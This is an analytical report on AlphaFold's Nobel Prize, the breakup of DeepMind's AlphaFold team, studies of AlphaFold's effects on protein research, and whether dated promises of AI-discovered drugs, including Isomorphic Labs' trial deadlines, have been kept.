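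Outsiders also contributed much to the sequence databases that AlphaFold 2 searches. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist at Seoul National University, helped build one of them, and many of its sequences came from public projects that sequenced DNA from soil, seawater and other places full of unknown microbes. The method of finding neighbouring amino acids from paired mutations dates from the 1990s, and in 2011 Debora Marks, Chris Sander and colleagues used it to work out three-dimensional shapes from sequences. A few years later Jinbo Xu, a computer scientist in Chicago, showed that deep neural networks could find the neighbours much more reliably, and DeepMind built on this line of work for the first AlphaFold in 2018.

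CASP provided the blind test. A chart in Hassabis's slides shows that the best team's average score barely changed from round to round for about a decade before AlphaFold.

That chart is also the best evidence of how much DeepMind added. Every academic group had access to the same archive and the same kinds of sequence data, and none came close. Once DeepMind had shown that it could be done and outlined its approach in late 2020, Baker's group quickly built its own program, RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate. Both teams published their methods on the same day in July 2021.

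Hassabis told his Nobel audience that a problem suits AI when it has an enormous number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Protein structure prediction met these conditions without a good simulator because it had plenty of data. Alzheimer's disease fits them much less well, since trials take years to show whether a drug works and nobody has a simulator of a human brain.

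### How Hassabis and the companies used the prize

On the day of the announcement, Hassabis said in a statement on DeepMind's website that he hoped people would look back on AlphaFold as the "first proof point" of AI's potential to speed up science. He was more modest in a telephone interview with the Nobel Prize's website, *Demis Hassabis* (2024), where he talked about the incredible things the best scientists could do when "paired with these kinds of tools".

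His lecture on 8 December 2024 connected AlphaFold to AGI at much greater length. It opened with DeepMind's founding in 2010 "to build AGI" and ended by calling AGI "the ultimate general-purpose tool to help us understand the universe". To get from one to the other, Hassabis argued as follows:

1. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and AlphaFold do essentially the same thing. Each learns a model of its problem and uses the model to guide a search through a huge number of possibilities.
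2. Many other problems have this form, such as finding a drug among all possible molecules.
3. Perhaps, then, a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature.

He called the third step a conjecture, which is fair, since a handful of successes cannot establish a claim about every pattern in nature. His audience could also accept all three steps without wanting AGI. If a learned model and a guided search can solve many scientific problems, scientists could build a separate system for each one, as DeepMind did for Go and for proteins. He did not argue in the lecture that a single general system would do better.

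Hassabis continued to link the prize-winning work with AGI. In a March 2025 lecture in Cambridge, reported by the university, he said he had always believed that AGI could be the ultimate general-purpose tool for understanding the universe. He also compared AlphaFold's output to "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". The figure seems to come from multiplying 200 million proteins by the roughly five years a student might once have spent on a single structure. The comparison holds only if every prediction is equal to a measurement and all 200 million structures were wanted.

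Alphabet's drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, posted the Nobel lecture on its website in January 2025. In the accompanying text, *Nobel Prize lecture* (2025), it described Hassabis as its chief executive and a Nobel laureate, and said AlphaFold 2 had inspired its founding. Although the company had not won the prize, the post could easily give readers a better opinion of its drugs.

Rival companies used the prestige of the Nobel Prize less directly. Two days after the chemistry announcement, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which measures powerful AI against Nobel laureates. The timing was presumably a coincidence. In 2026 his company hired one of the chemistry laureates.

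### What became of the AlphaFold team

Jumper announced on 19 June 2026 that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years. He was no longer working on proteins by then. Roy, Love and Metz's *Nobel prize winner John Jumper to leave Google's DeepMind for Anthropic* described him as a key member of the team building Google's AI coding tools, which the company had struggled to sell to businesses. Hassabis replied that AlphaFold had been "lighting the way for how AI can benefit humanity". Jumper did not say what he would do at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*.

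In late July the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. According to The Decoder's summary, *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors over the previous year. Some went to projects built on Gemini, Google's large language model, and others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics or Isomorphic Labs. Almost a quarter of the papers' full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, were joining him at Anthropic.

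"Our strategy over the last nine years has been to focus on grand challenges", Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on AI for science, told the Financial Times, with a concrete goal for every project. "The strategy has evolved." DeepMind now also builds Gemini-powered systems to assist scientists and, eventually, to automate parts of their work. Some of the team moved to other specialised scientific projects, so The Decoder's description of the old approach as abandoned is too strong.

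Randolph found scientists fairly relaxed about the breakup of DeepMind's AlphaFold team (*Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Scientific American, August 2026). A DeepMind spokesperson told her that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, and the public database and prediction server are still available. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, found the decision "not surprising". He thought DeepMind had picked protein structure because it offered a clean way to prove to itself and the world that its methods worked. "They did it," he said. "What's the next mission?"

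Moult added that AlphaFold's known weak points, such as shape-switching and binding, "certainly aren't fully solved yet". But academic groups have already reproduced and extended much of AlphaFold, so biologists do not depend on DeepMind to continue the work.

The spokesperson's defence answers the suggestion that Google suddenly gave up on science in the summer of 2026. But it also dates many of the moves to before August 2025, less than a year after the prize, when Hassabis was still presenting AlphaFold as a reason for optimism about AGI.

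On 5 August 2026, Hassabis and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over the running of Google DeepMind and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while remaining chief executive of Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge as senior vice president. Some later articles get Hassabis's role wrong. Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) lists him as "CEO and Chair", although it also reports that Google had abolished the standalone post of chief executive.

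The reorganisation weakens AlphaFold as an argument for general AI, though not as a scientific achievement. A specialist team built AlphaFold to meet one measurable goal. Equally important discoveries by Gemini-based systems would be evidence for the newer strategy, but AlphaFold is not, because DeepMind did not build it that way. Google may still be right to change course, since a general system that helps with a thousand problems could be worth more than a perfect solution to one. But the decision to move staff shows only that Google expects this or feels pressed by its competitors. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Google's next flagship Gemini model was months late.

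Trust in the developer suffers more directly. People who trust Google DeepMind with AGI because of AlphaFold are trusting an organisation that has dispersed the AlphaFold team and lost one of its two Nobel laureates to a rival. Kavukcuoglu, who now runs it, still wants to build AGI. He described this as its guiding ambition in an interview, which Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) covered in November.

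Hassabis does not seem to think AlphaFold has settled the matter either. "It's time for AI to prove its unequivocal value to the world," he wrote to staff in August, and he thought the best way to do that was to help cure diseases like cancer.

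## What has AlphaFold changed in biology and medicine so far?

When Hassabis told his staff in August 2026 that AI still had to prove its value, biologists had been using AlphaFold 2 for five years. Several research teams have since measured its effects. Basic research has moved towards proteins whose structures nobody had measured, and laboratories run about as many structure experiments as before. Early drug research on the newly predicted proteins has not visibly grown.

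The best evidence for this comes from *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), an economics working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

### Proteins with and without a known structure

In July 2021 DeepMind put its first 365,000 predicted protein structures online. The predictions added little for proteins whose structures laboratories had already measured, but for most other proteins they were the first detailed structures available. Hill and Stein treated this difference as a natural experiment. If AlphaFold matters to research, scientists should have turned towards the proteins without measured structures after 2021.

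Hill and Stein studied 546,646 proteins from Swiss-Prot, a catalogue in which trained biologists link each protein to the papers that add to knowledge of it. Only 8% of these proteins had a measured structure before AlphaFold's release. They counted the papers linked to each protein every year from 2017 to 2024, leaving out those that reported structures.

From 2017 to 2020, the solved proteins averaged 4.8 papers each and the unsolved ones 0.55, because biologists tend to measure the proteins they already care about. Hill and Stein therefore compared growth rates rather than numbers of papers. They assumed that without AlphaFold both groups would have grown or shrunk by the same percentage, as they roughly did before 2021.

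After AlphaFold's release, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to solved ones, depending on how one counts papers that cover several proteins. By 2024 the relative increase was 35 to 40%. It appeared first in research on what proteins do. Papers on disease and on how proteins interact began to show a relative increase around 2023, which reached 60% or more by 2024.

Andrea Pauli's laboratory, which studies fertilisation in zebrafish, had found a protein called Bouncer on the egg but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold supplied a structure for Tmem81, a sperm protein with no known role in reproduction. The structure led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join up to recognise Bouncer, and their experiments confirmed it.

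The percentages describe one group relative to the other, so they do not show that biologists wrote 40% more papers about unsolved proteins. Hill and Stein's estimates imply that the yearly number of catalogued papers fell in both groups after 2021, by about 39% for solved proteins and 29% for unsolved ones. Much of that fall probably reflects the time curators take to add new papers, and the comparison still holds if they are equally slow with both groups. A heading in NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that AlphaFold "expanded" research on neglected proteins, which goes a little further than a relative gain can support.

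It is unclear how much of the shift AlphaFold caused. Papers about unsolved proteins cite the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers about solved ones, which suggests that AlphaFold was a cause. But only about 2% of all protein papers from 2024 cite it. If AlphaFold caused the whole shift, roughly a quarter of that year's papers on unsolved proteins would not exist without it, yet at most about 3% of that year's papers on unsolved proteins cite it. Hill and Stein suggest that many scientists use the predictions without citing them. That is plausible, since looking up a structure in a free database hardly feels like something to cite, but something else may have caused part of the shift.

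DeepMind's database leaves out the very shortest proteins, so Hill and Stein also compared short proteins on either side of the cut-off. Research on those with a prediction rose much more, but the margin of error for 2024 runs from a doubling to a 200-fold increase. The test supports the direction of the effect but gives almost no information about its size.

### Do scientists trust the predictions?

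Biologists have kept measuring proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, possibly because they do not fully trust its predictions. Hill and Stein looked at 61,638 structures that laboratories sent to the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024 and found no slowdown after AlphaFold's release in July 2021. More than 60% of the latest deposits used data collected after the release, so scientists were not just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing experimental structures at about the same rate.

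Habit may explain some of this. Many structural biologists have tenure and skills that took years to learn, and may go on measuring structures after it has stopped being useful. But they also have good reasons not to rely on a prediction alone. Hill and Stein cite a 2024 study in which Terwilliger and colleagues checked about 100 predictions against experiments and estimated that around 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. An experimenter can also measure a protein with a particular drug attached, while AlphaFold 2 predicts its default shape.

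AlphaFold has changed how experimenters work. In X-ray crystallography, scientists have to work out a protein's structure from the pattern that X-rays make as they scatter off a crystal. The usual shortcut, molecular replacement, starts from the known structure of a similar protein and adjusts it until it fits the data. Before AlphaFold, scientists used this shortcut for just under half of the structures that resembled nothing in the archive of known structures. Afterwards the share rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, AlphaFold predictions were the starting point for more than half of the structures that had no close relative, were solved by molecular replacement and have a starting model on record.

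This use requires only limited trust, because a badly wrong starting model will usually fail to fit the measurements. Terwilliger and colleagues call the predictions "valuable hypotheses" in their title, which fairly describes how most experimenters treat them. But *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) notes that researchers in early drug discovery sometimes rely directly on confident predictions when no measured structure exists.

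*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026), a preprint from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and two universities, roughly estimates how many experimenters use AlphaFold by counting citations. About a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 came with a paper that cites AlphaFold 2. The share was nearly twice as high for cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins, as for X-ray work. Uptake was very fast at first and then began to level off, as with many earlier laboratory tools.

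### Early drug research

An early step in finding a drug is to test many molecules against a protein and see which ones bind to it. Hill and Stein repeated their comparison on the results of such tests in ChEMBL, a public database, and found no significant shift towards the previously unsolved proteins.

The estimate is an increase of about 2%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%. The data therefore can't rule out a drug effect as large as the average shift in basic research. The test also misses much of the most important work, because drug companies often don't publish their experiments. The failure to detect a rise is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

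A large effect on drug discovery so far would be surprising, because a structure alone does not show that a protein matters to a disease. Chemists are unlikely to pay to find molecules that bind to a protein until biologists have shown that it matters through experiments on cells and animals. Hill and Stein think this biological research may now be catching up, since papers linking proteins with newly predicted structures to disease have increased.

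They also doubt that scientists had already measured all the proteins worth targeting, in which case AlphaFold would have little to add. A US government programme estimated that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of these.

### Comparing users with non-users

The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation, examined whether scientists who use AlphaFold produce more than those who don't. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) gathered publications, patents, protein structures and clinical articles from 2018 to early 2025. They counted scientists as users from the first time they cited AlphaFold 2, and compared changes in users' output over time with those of other structural biologists who had similar publication records, fields and locations.

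Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted structures at rates 45 to 49% higher than the comparison group. These structures also tended to be less like known ones, though often less sharp, perhaps because unfamiliar proteins are harder to measure. The other results vary a good deal with what one compares:

| Outcome, compared with ordinary structural biology | Papers | Researchers | Laboratories |
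|---|---|---|---|
| Number of publications | Not applicable | 2.5% higher | 5.1% higher |
| Citations from patents | 36.8% higher | 22.6% higher | 34.2% higher |
| Later citations of those patents | Higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Citations from clinical articles | About twice as likely | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The rise of nearly half in AlphaFold users' structures can be consistent with Hill and Stein's flat total. If users account for a fifth of new structures, a 45% rise in their output would lift the total by only about 7%, which would be hard to see in figures that fluctuate every quarter.

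The more serious problem is that scientists choose whether to use AlphaFold. Ambitious, well-funded laboratories may adopt a new tool first, and they would have done better anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to correct for this by matching users with similar non-users, but they acknowledge that clear differences between the laboratories remained and may explain some of the results. Users may also choose AlphaFold because of the problem they are working on. Someone trying to solve a protein unlike any other needs a predicted starting model more than someone solving a familiar one, so users' structures would look more novel even if AlphaFold had never changed which proteins scientists chose to study.

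### Patents, clinical articles and DeepMind's account

The patent figures in the table compare AlphaFold with ordinary structural biology. Any important new technique should attract more patents than the average paper, so this is a weak test of a Nobel-winning method. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson therefore also assembled three comparison groups of highly cited work: other AI methods, protein prediction methods without AI, and other advances in structural biology.

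Compared with these groups, AlphaFold still leads on most measures of structure submissions and has a much stronger link to disease research. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also single out patent quality, measured by how often later patents cite a patent, as distinguishing AlphaFold papers from rival methods, but their summary claims no such lead in the number of patent citations. The patent citation figure is therefore good evidence that AlphaFold is more useful to inventors than a typical paper, but not that it is more useful than other successful methods.

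Papers linked to AlphaFold are about twice as likely as ordinary ones to be cited in a clinical article, an advantage roughly double that of other prediction methods. But scientists and laboratories that adopt AlphaFold show no clear gain in clinical citations overall. Only those that adopt prediction methods without AI do. One possible explanation is that scientists use AlphaFold on projects that were already closest to medicine.

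Both findings also rest on small numbers. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found about 41,000 papers that cite AlphaFold 2 directly, but only 267 clinical articles and 100 patents cite any of those papers.

In *Five years of impact*, its November 2025 anniversary post, DeepMind calls the study independent but reports its results selectively. It repeats the doubled chance of a clinical citation and the higher chance of a patent citation, and notes that the comparison is with "typical works in structural biology". It leaves out the rival methods and the lack of a clinical gain for researchers and laboratories. It also applies the rise of over 40% to "novel" structures, whereas the study's summary gives that figure for structure submissions in general and reports novelty separately.

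Some of the usage figures need similar care. According to DeepMind, over 3 million researchers have used the AlphaFold database, including over 1 million in low- and middle-income countries. The Nobel announcement a year earlier put the total at 2 million. Nothing suggests these numbers are wrong, but a person who looks up one protein presumably counts as a user. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson estimate that about 778,000 scientists have worked on research that builds strongly on AlphaFold, directly or through other papers.

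DeepMind also writes that more than 35,000 papers cite AlphaFold and that over 200,000 "incorporated elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methodology". The second number must include papers that don't cite AlphaFold, since it is larger than the first. It probably comes from the Innovation Growth Lab study, which followed chains of citations up to three steps long. The study's percentages imply that about 28,000 papers use AlphaFold directly as a method. The rest use the methods of a paper that used AlphaFold, or of a paper further down the chain. The study had data on the purpose of only about a third of the citations and estimated the purpose of the others.

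DeepMind's post gives no source for its claim that over 30% of AlphaFold-related research focuses on disease. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found disease terms in about 8% of the papers that cite AlphaFold directly and 12% of those linked to it through other citations. The gap may exist because DeepMind defined disease research more broadly, since the researchers' method relies on standard medical index terms that many papers lack.

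### Has AlphaFold widened research or narrowed it?

AlphaFold was trained on proteins that scientists had already chosen to study, and its predictions are best for familiar proteins. It could encourage scientists to study unfamiliar proteins by giving them a first look, or it could draw them back to familiar ones. Recent studies disagree about which has happened.

Mohnen and Gans compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. They estimate that deposits of experimental structures rose by 41% for a protein that AlphaFold covers completely. Nearly all of the increase came from further work on proteins that already had a structure, where deposits rose by 64%. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and those that were solved tended to be close relatives of proteins with known structures.

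Scientists also deposited more structures that show a protein in a new shape or bound to another molecule, and fewer that were the first from a family of related proteins or showed a new fold. Experimenters seem to have turned to questions that AlphaFold 2 leaves open.

Mohnen and Gans worry about how this affects later AI systems, which will be trained on the results of today's experiments. A laboratory gains little from solving an unfamiliar protein just because a future AI system would learn from it. Later systems may therefore get plenty of data about how known proteins move and bind, but less about unfamiliar ones. This is a prediction from their model, and they did not test whether any later system performs worse.

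Sun and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. For years, the share of new structures that came from proteins unlike those already in the archive had fallen by about 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than it would have been had the decline continued. The change was concentrated in proteins that AlphaFold predicts with confidence and in papers that cite it. In the wider biomedical literature, papers that use protein structures also focused more on genes whose proteins have no measured structure, which fits what Hill and Stein found.

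The studies disagree partly because they define novelty differently. Sun and colleagues call a protein novel if no earlier structure shares about 70% or more of its amino acid sequence. Mohnen and Gans measure how far a protein is from its nearest solved relative, and note that proteins sharing more than 30% of their sequence almost always have the same fold. A protein that shares 60% of its sequence with a solved one is therefore novel in the first study but close to known proteins in the second. Both papers could be right if scientists are solving more moderately unfamiliar proteins and fewer very unfamiliar ones.

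The studies also use different baselines. Sun and colleagues followed the whole field over time, so their result depends on a guess about how the old trend would have continued, and they accept that laboratories reopening after Covid may have contributed. Mohnen and Gans compared well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones in the same years, which controls for changes that affected both groups alike. But well-predicted proteins tend to have many known relatives, and interest in them might have grown anyway. Mohnen and Gans adjusted for this as far as the data allowed.

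The two results remain hard to reconcile with Hill and Stein's finding that the average AlphaFold confidence for newly measured proteins fell by only about one point on a scale of 100. If experimenters had moved strongly towards well-predicted proteins, that average should have risen slightly. Hill and Stein also cite work by Jerry Qian, who found that structural biologists move away from very well-predicted proteins within narrow classes. The evidence on the direction of experimental work is therefore mixed. It is better established that other basic research has shifted towards previously unsolved proteins, since Sun and colleagues found much the same thing with different data and methods.

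### What it is too early to know

Hill and Stein's figures on papers and drug tests end in 2024, about three years after the release. A structure typically takes 11 months to go from data collection to the archive and another five to become public, so these studies mostly cover projects that began soon after the release. They also concern AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3 came out only in 2024 and could have larger effects on medicine.

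Drugs take even longer to develop. By the usual timetable, a team that began work on a new protein in 2021 because of a prediction would only now be finishing its search for a molecule, so new medicines could not yet appear in these studies. DeepMind's own best medical example is at the same early stage. AlphaFold 2 helped scientists work out the shape of apoB100, the main protein in "bad" cholesterol, which may help companies design heart drugs.

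If Hill and Stein are right that biologists are laying the groundwork, the number of published tests in the ChEMBL database of drug-like molecules against the newly predicted proteins should begin to rise over the next few years. If it has not risen by about 2030, it will be much harder to argue that a lack of structures held this research back.

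## Have the dated promises of AI-discovered drugs and cures been kept?

Slow progress towards new medicines is notable here because AI company leaders promised results by specific dates. Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug company that Demis Hassabis runs, promised human trials by the end of 2025 and missed that deadline. With weeks left in 2026, it had still not announced a trial, and Hassabis had declined to repeat the second deadline he had set. Most of the promises to cure disease are due in the 2030s, and some have no date.

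### Which predictions can anyone check?

Xataka's *Los consejeros delegados de las farmacéuticas no se creen que la IA* quotes Hassabis, Altman and Amodei on cures, in Spanish translation. CNA reported both dates Hassabis gave for trials, and NDTV covered Amodei's boldest claim and one by Elon Musk, who runs xAI. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis and an Anthropic board member, gave the Financial Times a more modest forecast. David Wainer's Wall Street Journal column *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, carried by Hindustan Times, includes that forecast.

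| Speaker | Date | Claim | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI will bring 50 to 100 years of medical progress, including a fall of 95% or more in cancer | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | No agreed starting date |
| Hassabis | 2025 | Isomorphic will have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Hassabis | April 2025 | AI could help cure all diseases, perhaps within the next decade | About 2035 | Open, and heavily hedged |
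| Hassabis | January 2026 | Isomorphic expects its first clinical trials | End of 2026 | No trial announced by 30 November |
| Amodei | September 2026 | AI could cure most major diseases | 2031 to 2036 | Open, and hedged |
| Amodei | November 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past" | November 2036 | Open |
| Altman | 2026 | He wants the cure for cancer and for Alzheimer's | None | A wish, so nothing to score |
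| Musk | Undated | Everyone will get medical care as good as the US President's | None | Too vague |
| Narasimhan | November 2026 | AI could cut average drug development from 12 years to about 8 | About 2036 | Open |

The two trial dates are the easiest to check, because a company either gives a drug to a person by the date or does not. Narasimhan's forecast is nearly as easy to check, since analysts already track how long drugs take to develop.

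The claims about cures are vaguer. Someone who says AI "could" cure most major diseases by 2036 can still say that it could have, even if none are cured by then. Amodei's November claim is firmer, but he did not say how rare cancer must become to count as a relic, or whether it must disappear as smallpox has. The 95% fall in his 2024 essay is a more usable threshold, and it seems fair to hold him to it.

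Someone would also have to work out how much of any improvement came from AI. Cancer death rates in many rich countries had been falling for decades before AlphaFold existed, so a further fall by 2036 would be weak evidence that AI had helped unless it were much faster than before.

### Isomorphic Labs and its first trial

Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to turn AlphaFold's success into medicines. If the science case has a commercial test, this company is it.

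At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Hassabis announced a new date for Isomorphic's first trials. *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (Reuters, 2026) repeated that date in May, when the company raised the money. Hassabis said at the time that "we have shown our approach is fundamentally sound".

He had some grounds for this. In February the company had published a technical report on IsoDDE, its drug design software. According to The Pharma Letter, the company claimed that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the pairs of proteins and drugs least like its training data, and that it predicted binding strength better than physics-based simulation. Predicting binding strength was the weak point of every method in CASP's 2024 test, so this would be an important advance. But nobody outside the company has replicated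 the results, and no person had taken any of its molecules.

On 17 November the company raised another $5 billion. In its announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results, meaning results from before any human test, "setting the stage for clinical entry", but gave no date. Hassabis also declined to give one in a Bloomberg interview, carried in NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round*, but said the company was on track with its regulatory submissions and would have more to announce in 2027. Wainer wrote on 30 November that the company would say only that it was in late preclinical development and "gearing up for clinical trials".

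There is no public sign that any patient has taken an Isomorphic drug. The company would have had strong reason to mention a first patient while it was raising $5 billion.

Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reported in July that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the company's first compound for human trials that January. This is probably a mistake. According to The Pharma Letter's profile, written after the May fundraising, the company still expected to file its first Investigational New Drug application, which the FDA must receive before it can clear a new drug for human trials. Exame names no source for the claim, and its reporter may have misunderstood the trial date that Hassabis announced in January.

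Reports also differ on how close the company is to a clinical trial. The Pharma Letter says several of the company's drugs are already in the laboratory and animal studies required for an application to begin trials. Bloomberg reported in November that the company was only "near preclinical studies" for its first cancer programme. These studies usually take one to two years, so a trial might not begin until 2028 if Bloomberg is right, though it could begin in 2027 if The Pharma Letter is.

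A delay of a year or two is ordinary in drug development and does not show that Isomorphic's science is bad. But starting a trial was the easiest of Hassabis's predictions to fulfil, since the company largely controlled the timing and the drug did not have to work. He was wrong about an event less than a year away at his own company, which is a reason to discount his ten-year prediction about all diseases.

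Investors still valued the company at a reported $50 billion, which Wainer notes is more than Biogen or BioNTech, both of which sell medicines. Konstantine Buhler, a partner at Sequoia Capital, which co-led the funding round, said he was confident that Isomorphic would reach trials because it had found scaling laws for its models. Scaling laws are regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data that go into it. Investors may be able to use them to estimate how much better the models' predictions will get, but not how many of the resulting drugs will work.

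Drugmakers are interested too, though they have been more careful with their money. Eli Lilly paid $45 million up front in 2024 and could pay up to $1.7 billion more if its projects with Isomorphic go well. Novartis paid $37.5 million, with up to $1.2 billion to follow. Each paid about 3% of the possible total in advance, which is common for early research. Robinson (2026) reported the latest deal on 23 November in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*. It is also at an early stage, with MSD, known as Merck in the United States, seeking Isomorphic's help to find small molecules that act on one cancer target.

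Hassabis told Bloomberg that he wants a platform "to do hundreds of drugs a year". If he means drugs entering trials, 200 a year would produce about 16 approvals a year at the industry's usual success rate of 8%. That would still be extraordinary for one company. So far his company, Isomorphic Labs, has more than 20 programmes, none of which has reached trials.

### What counts as an AI-discovered drug?

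No regulator has approved an AI-designed drug, according to Bloomberg's November report. That may change within months, depending on what counts as AI-designed. AI can help choose a drug's target, design the molecule, or both, and drugmakers were using computers to design molecules long before ChatGPT.

Rentosertib meets the strictest definition of an AI-discovered drug. Insilico Medicine, a biotech company listed in Hong Kong, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Existing drugs can slow the disease but do not reverse it. Insilico reports in *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) that one of its AI systems picked out the target, a protein called TNIK, and another generated and improved the molecule.

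The main human evidence comes from a Phase 2a trial of 71 patients in China. Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that after 12 weeks this volume had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose, 60 milligrams once a day, and had fallen by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

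The gap of about 119 millilitres is encouraging, because patients with this disease normally get worse. But the 71 patients were split between a placebo and more than one dose, so each average comes from a small group, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. The researchers called for larger and longer trials.

Insilico has now started a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, which has already passed its early tests. The company gave the drug to the first patient in September 2026, according to Insilico Medicine (2026), and plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. Each patient will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Zuojun Xu, the doctor leading the trial, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase 3 "under favorable conditions", which means late 2029 at the earliest.

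Zasocitinib is much closer to approval, but it is less clearly an AI drug. It is a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, a disease that causes scaly patches of skin, and it blocks the protein TYK2. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with technology from Schrödinger, whose software combines machine learning with physics simulations of how molecules interact. The Japanese drugmaker Takeda then bought the drug for $4 billion.

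AI did not find the drug's target, since Bristol Myers Squibb already sold Sotyktu, a pill that acts on the same protein. Ramy Farid, Schrödinger's chief executive, told Wainer that people hadn't heard about the drug's origins "because we weren't calling it AI". The trade press now calls the drug AI-designed, as in the BioSpace headline *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*.

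The drug itself looks good. Takeda (2026) reported the following results from two Phase 3 trials, in which some patients took a placebo and others took apremilast, an older pill:

| Outcome by week 16 | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin, first trial | 71.4% | 32.1% | 10.7% |
| Clear or almost clear skin, second trial | 69.2% | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Completely clear skin, first trial | 39.9% | 8.0% | 0.7% |
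| Completely clear skin, second trial | 33.7% | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Any adverse event, both trials | 62.1% | 50.5% | 46.9% |
| Serious adverse event, both trials | 3.0% | 1.5% | Under 1% |

Takeda describes zasocitinib as generally well tolerated, and the most common problems were colds, other respiratory infections and acne. The higher rate of serious adverse events deserves attention, though trials count adverse events whether or not the drug caused them. In a later trial against Sotyktu, an older drug, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over two and a half times the rate on Sotyktu.

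The FDA has accepted Takeda's psoriasis drug application for priority review and aims to decide in the first quarter of 2027. If it approves the drug, many headlines will probably call it the first AI-designed medicine, which would be fair under a loose definition. Approval would be good news for people with psoriasis, and also a success for specialised chemistry software working on a target that scientists already understood.

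### Failures and success rates

Rentosertib and zasocitinib get attention partly because they have not failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) also describes VRG50635, a drug from Verge Genomics' AI work for treating the nerve disease ALS. It never got past an early-stage trial.

Few AI drugs have entered trials, so any success rate is uncertain. Bilodeau reports that they have tended to do better than traditional drugs in Phase 1, but that this advantage might not last. There is good reason to expect it to shrink. Software can help chemists design a molecule that the body absorbs well and tolerates, which may be enough for Phase 1, but success in Phase 2 also depends on the choice of target.

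### Why drugmakers are sceptical

Many drug company executives think the promises of AI cures are far too optimistic. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, told the Wall Street Journal (republished by Mint) that one technology leader's claim that AI would cure 90% of human disease in the next seven years was "complete BS."

As evidence, Leiden says that Vertex asked about 50 AI companies to analyse its data on 10,000 compounds, and that none of them produced a working drug. According to newmoney's *Θα θεραπεύσει η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη τον καρκίνο σε 10 χρόνια;*, a Greek account of the same report, he added that AI does not work by itself but is useful as a scientist's "co-pilot".

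Leiden's experience is relevant but not a strong test, because he did not say when the work took place, what the AI companies had to do, or what would have counted as a working drug. If he meant a drug that had succeeded in patients, even excellent projects would not have had enough time. Few AI companies claim that software can make a medicine without help from scientists. His result is a better argument against the most extravagant sales pitches than against AI in drug research.

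The stronger objection is that although AI is getting better at designing drugs, scientists still don't know which target a drug should act on for many diseases. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares the drug to a key and the target to a lock.

Better tools may even worsen the problem. Bruce Booth, an investor at Atlas Venture, counts more than 100 drug programmes aimed at each of the eight most popular targets, and he expects AI to increase the crowding. If designing molecules becomes easier while finding new targets stays hard, companies will design more molecules for the targets they already have.

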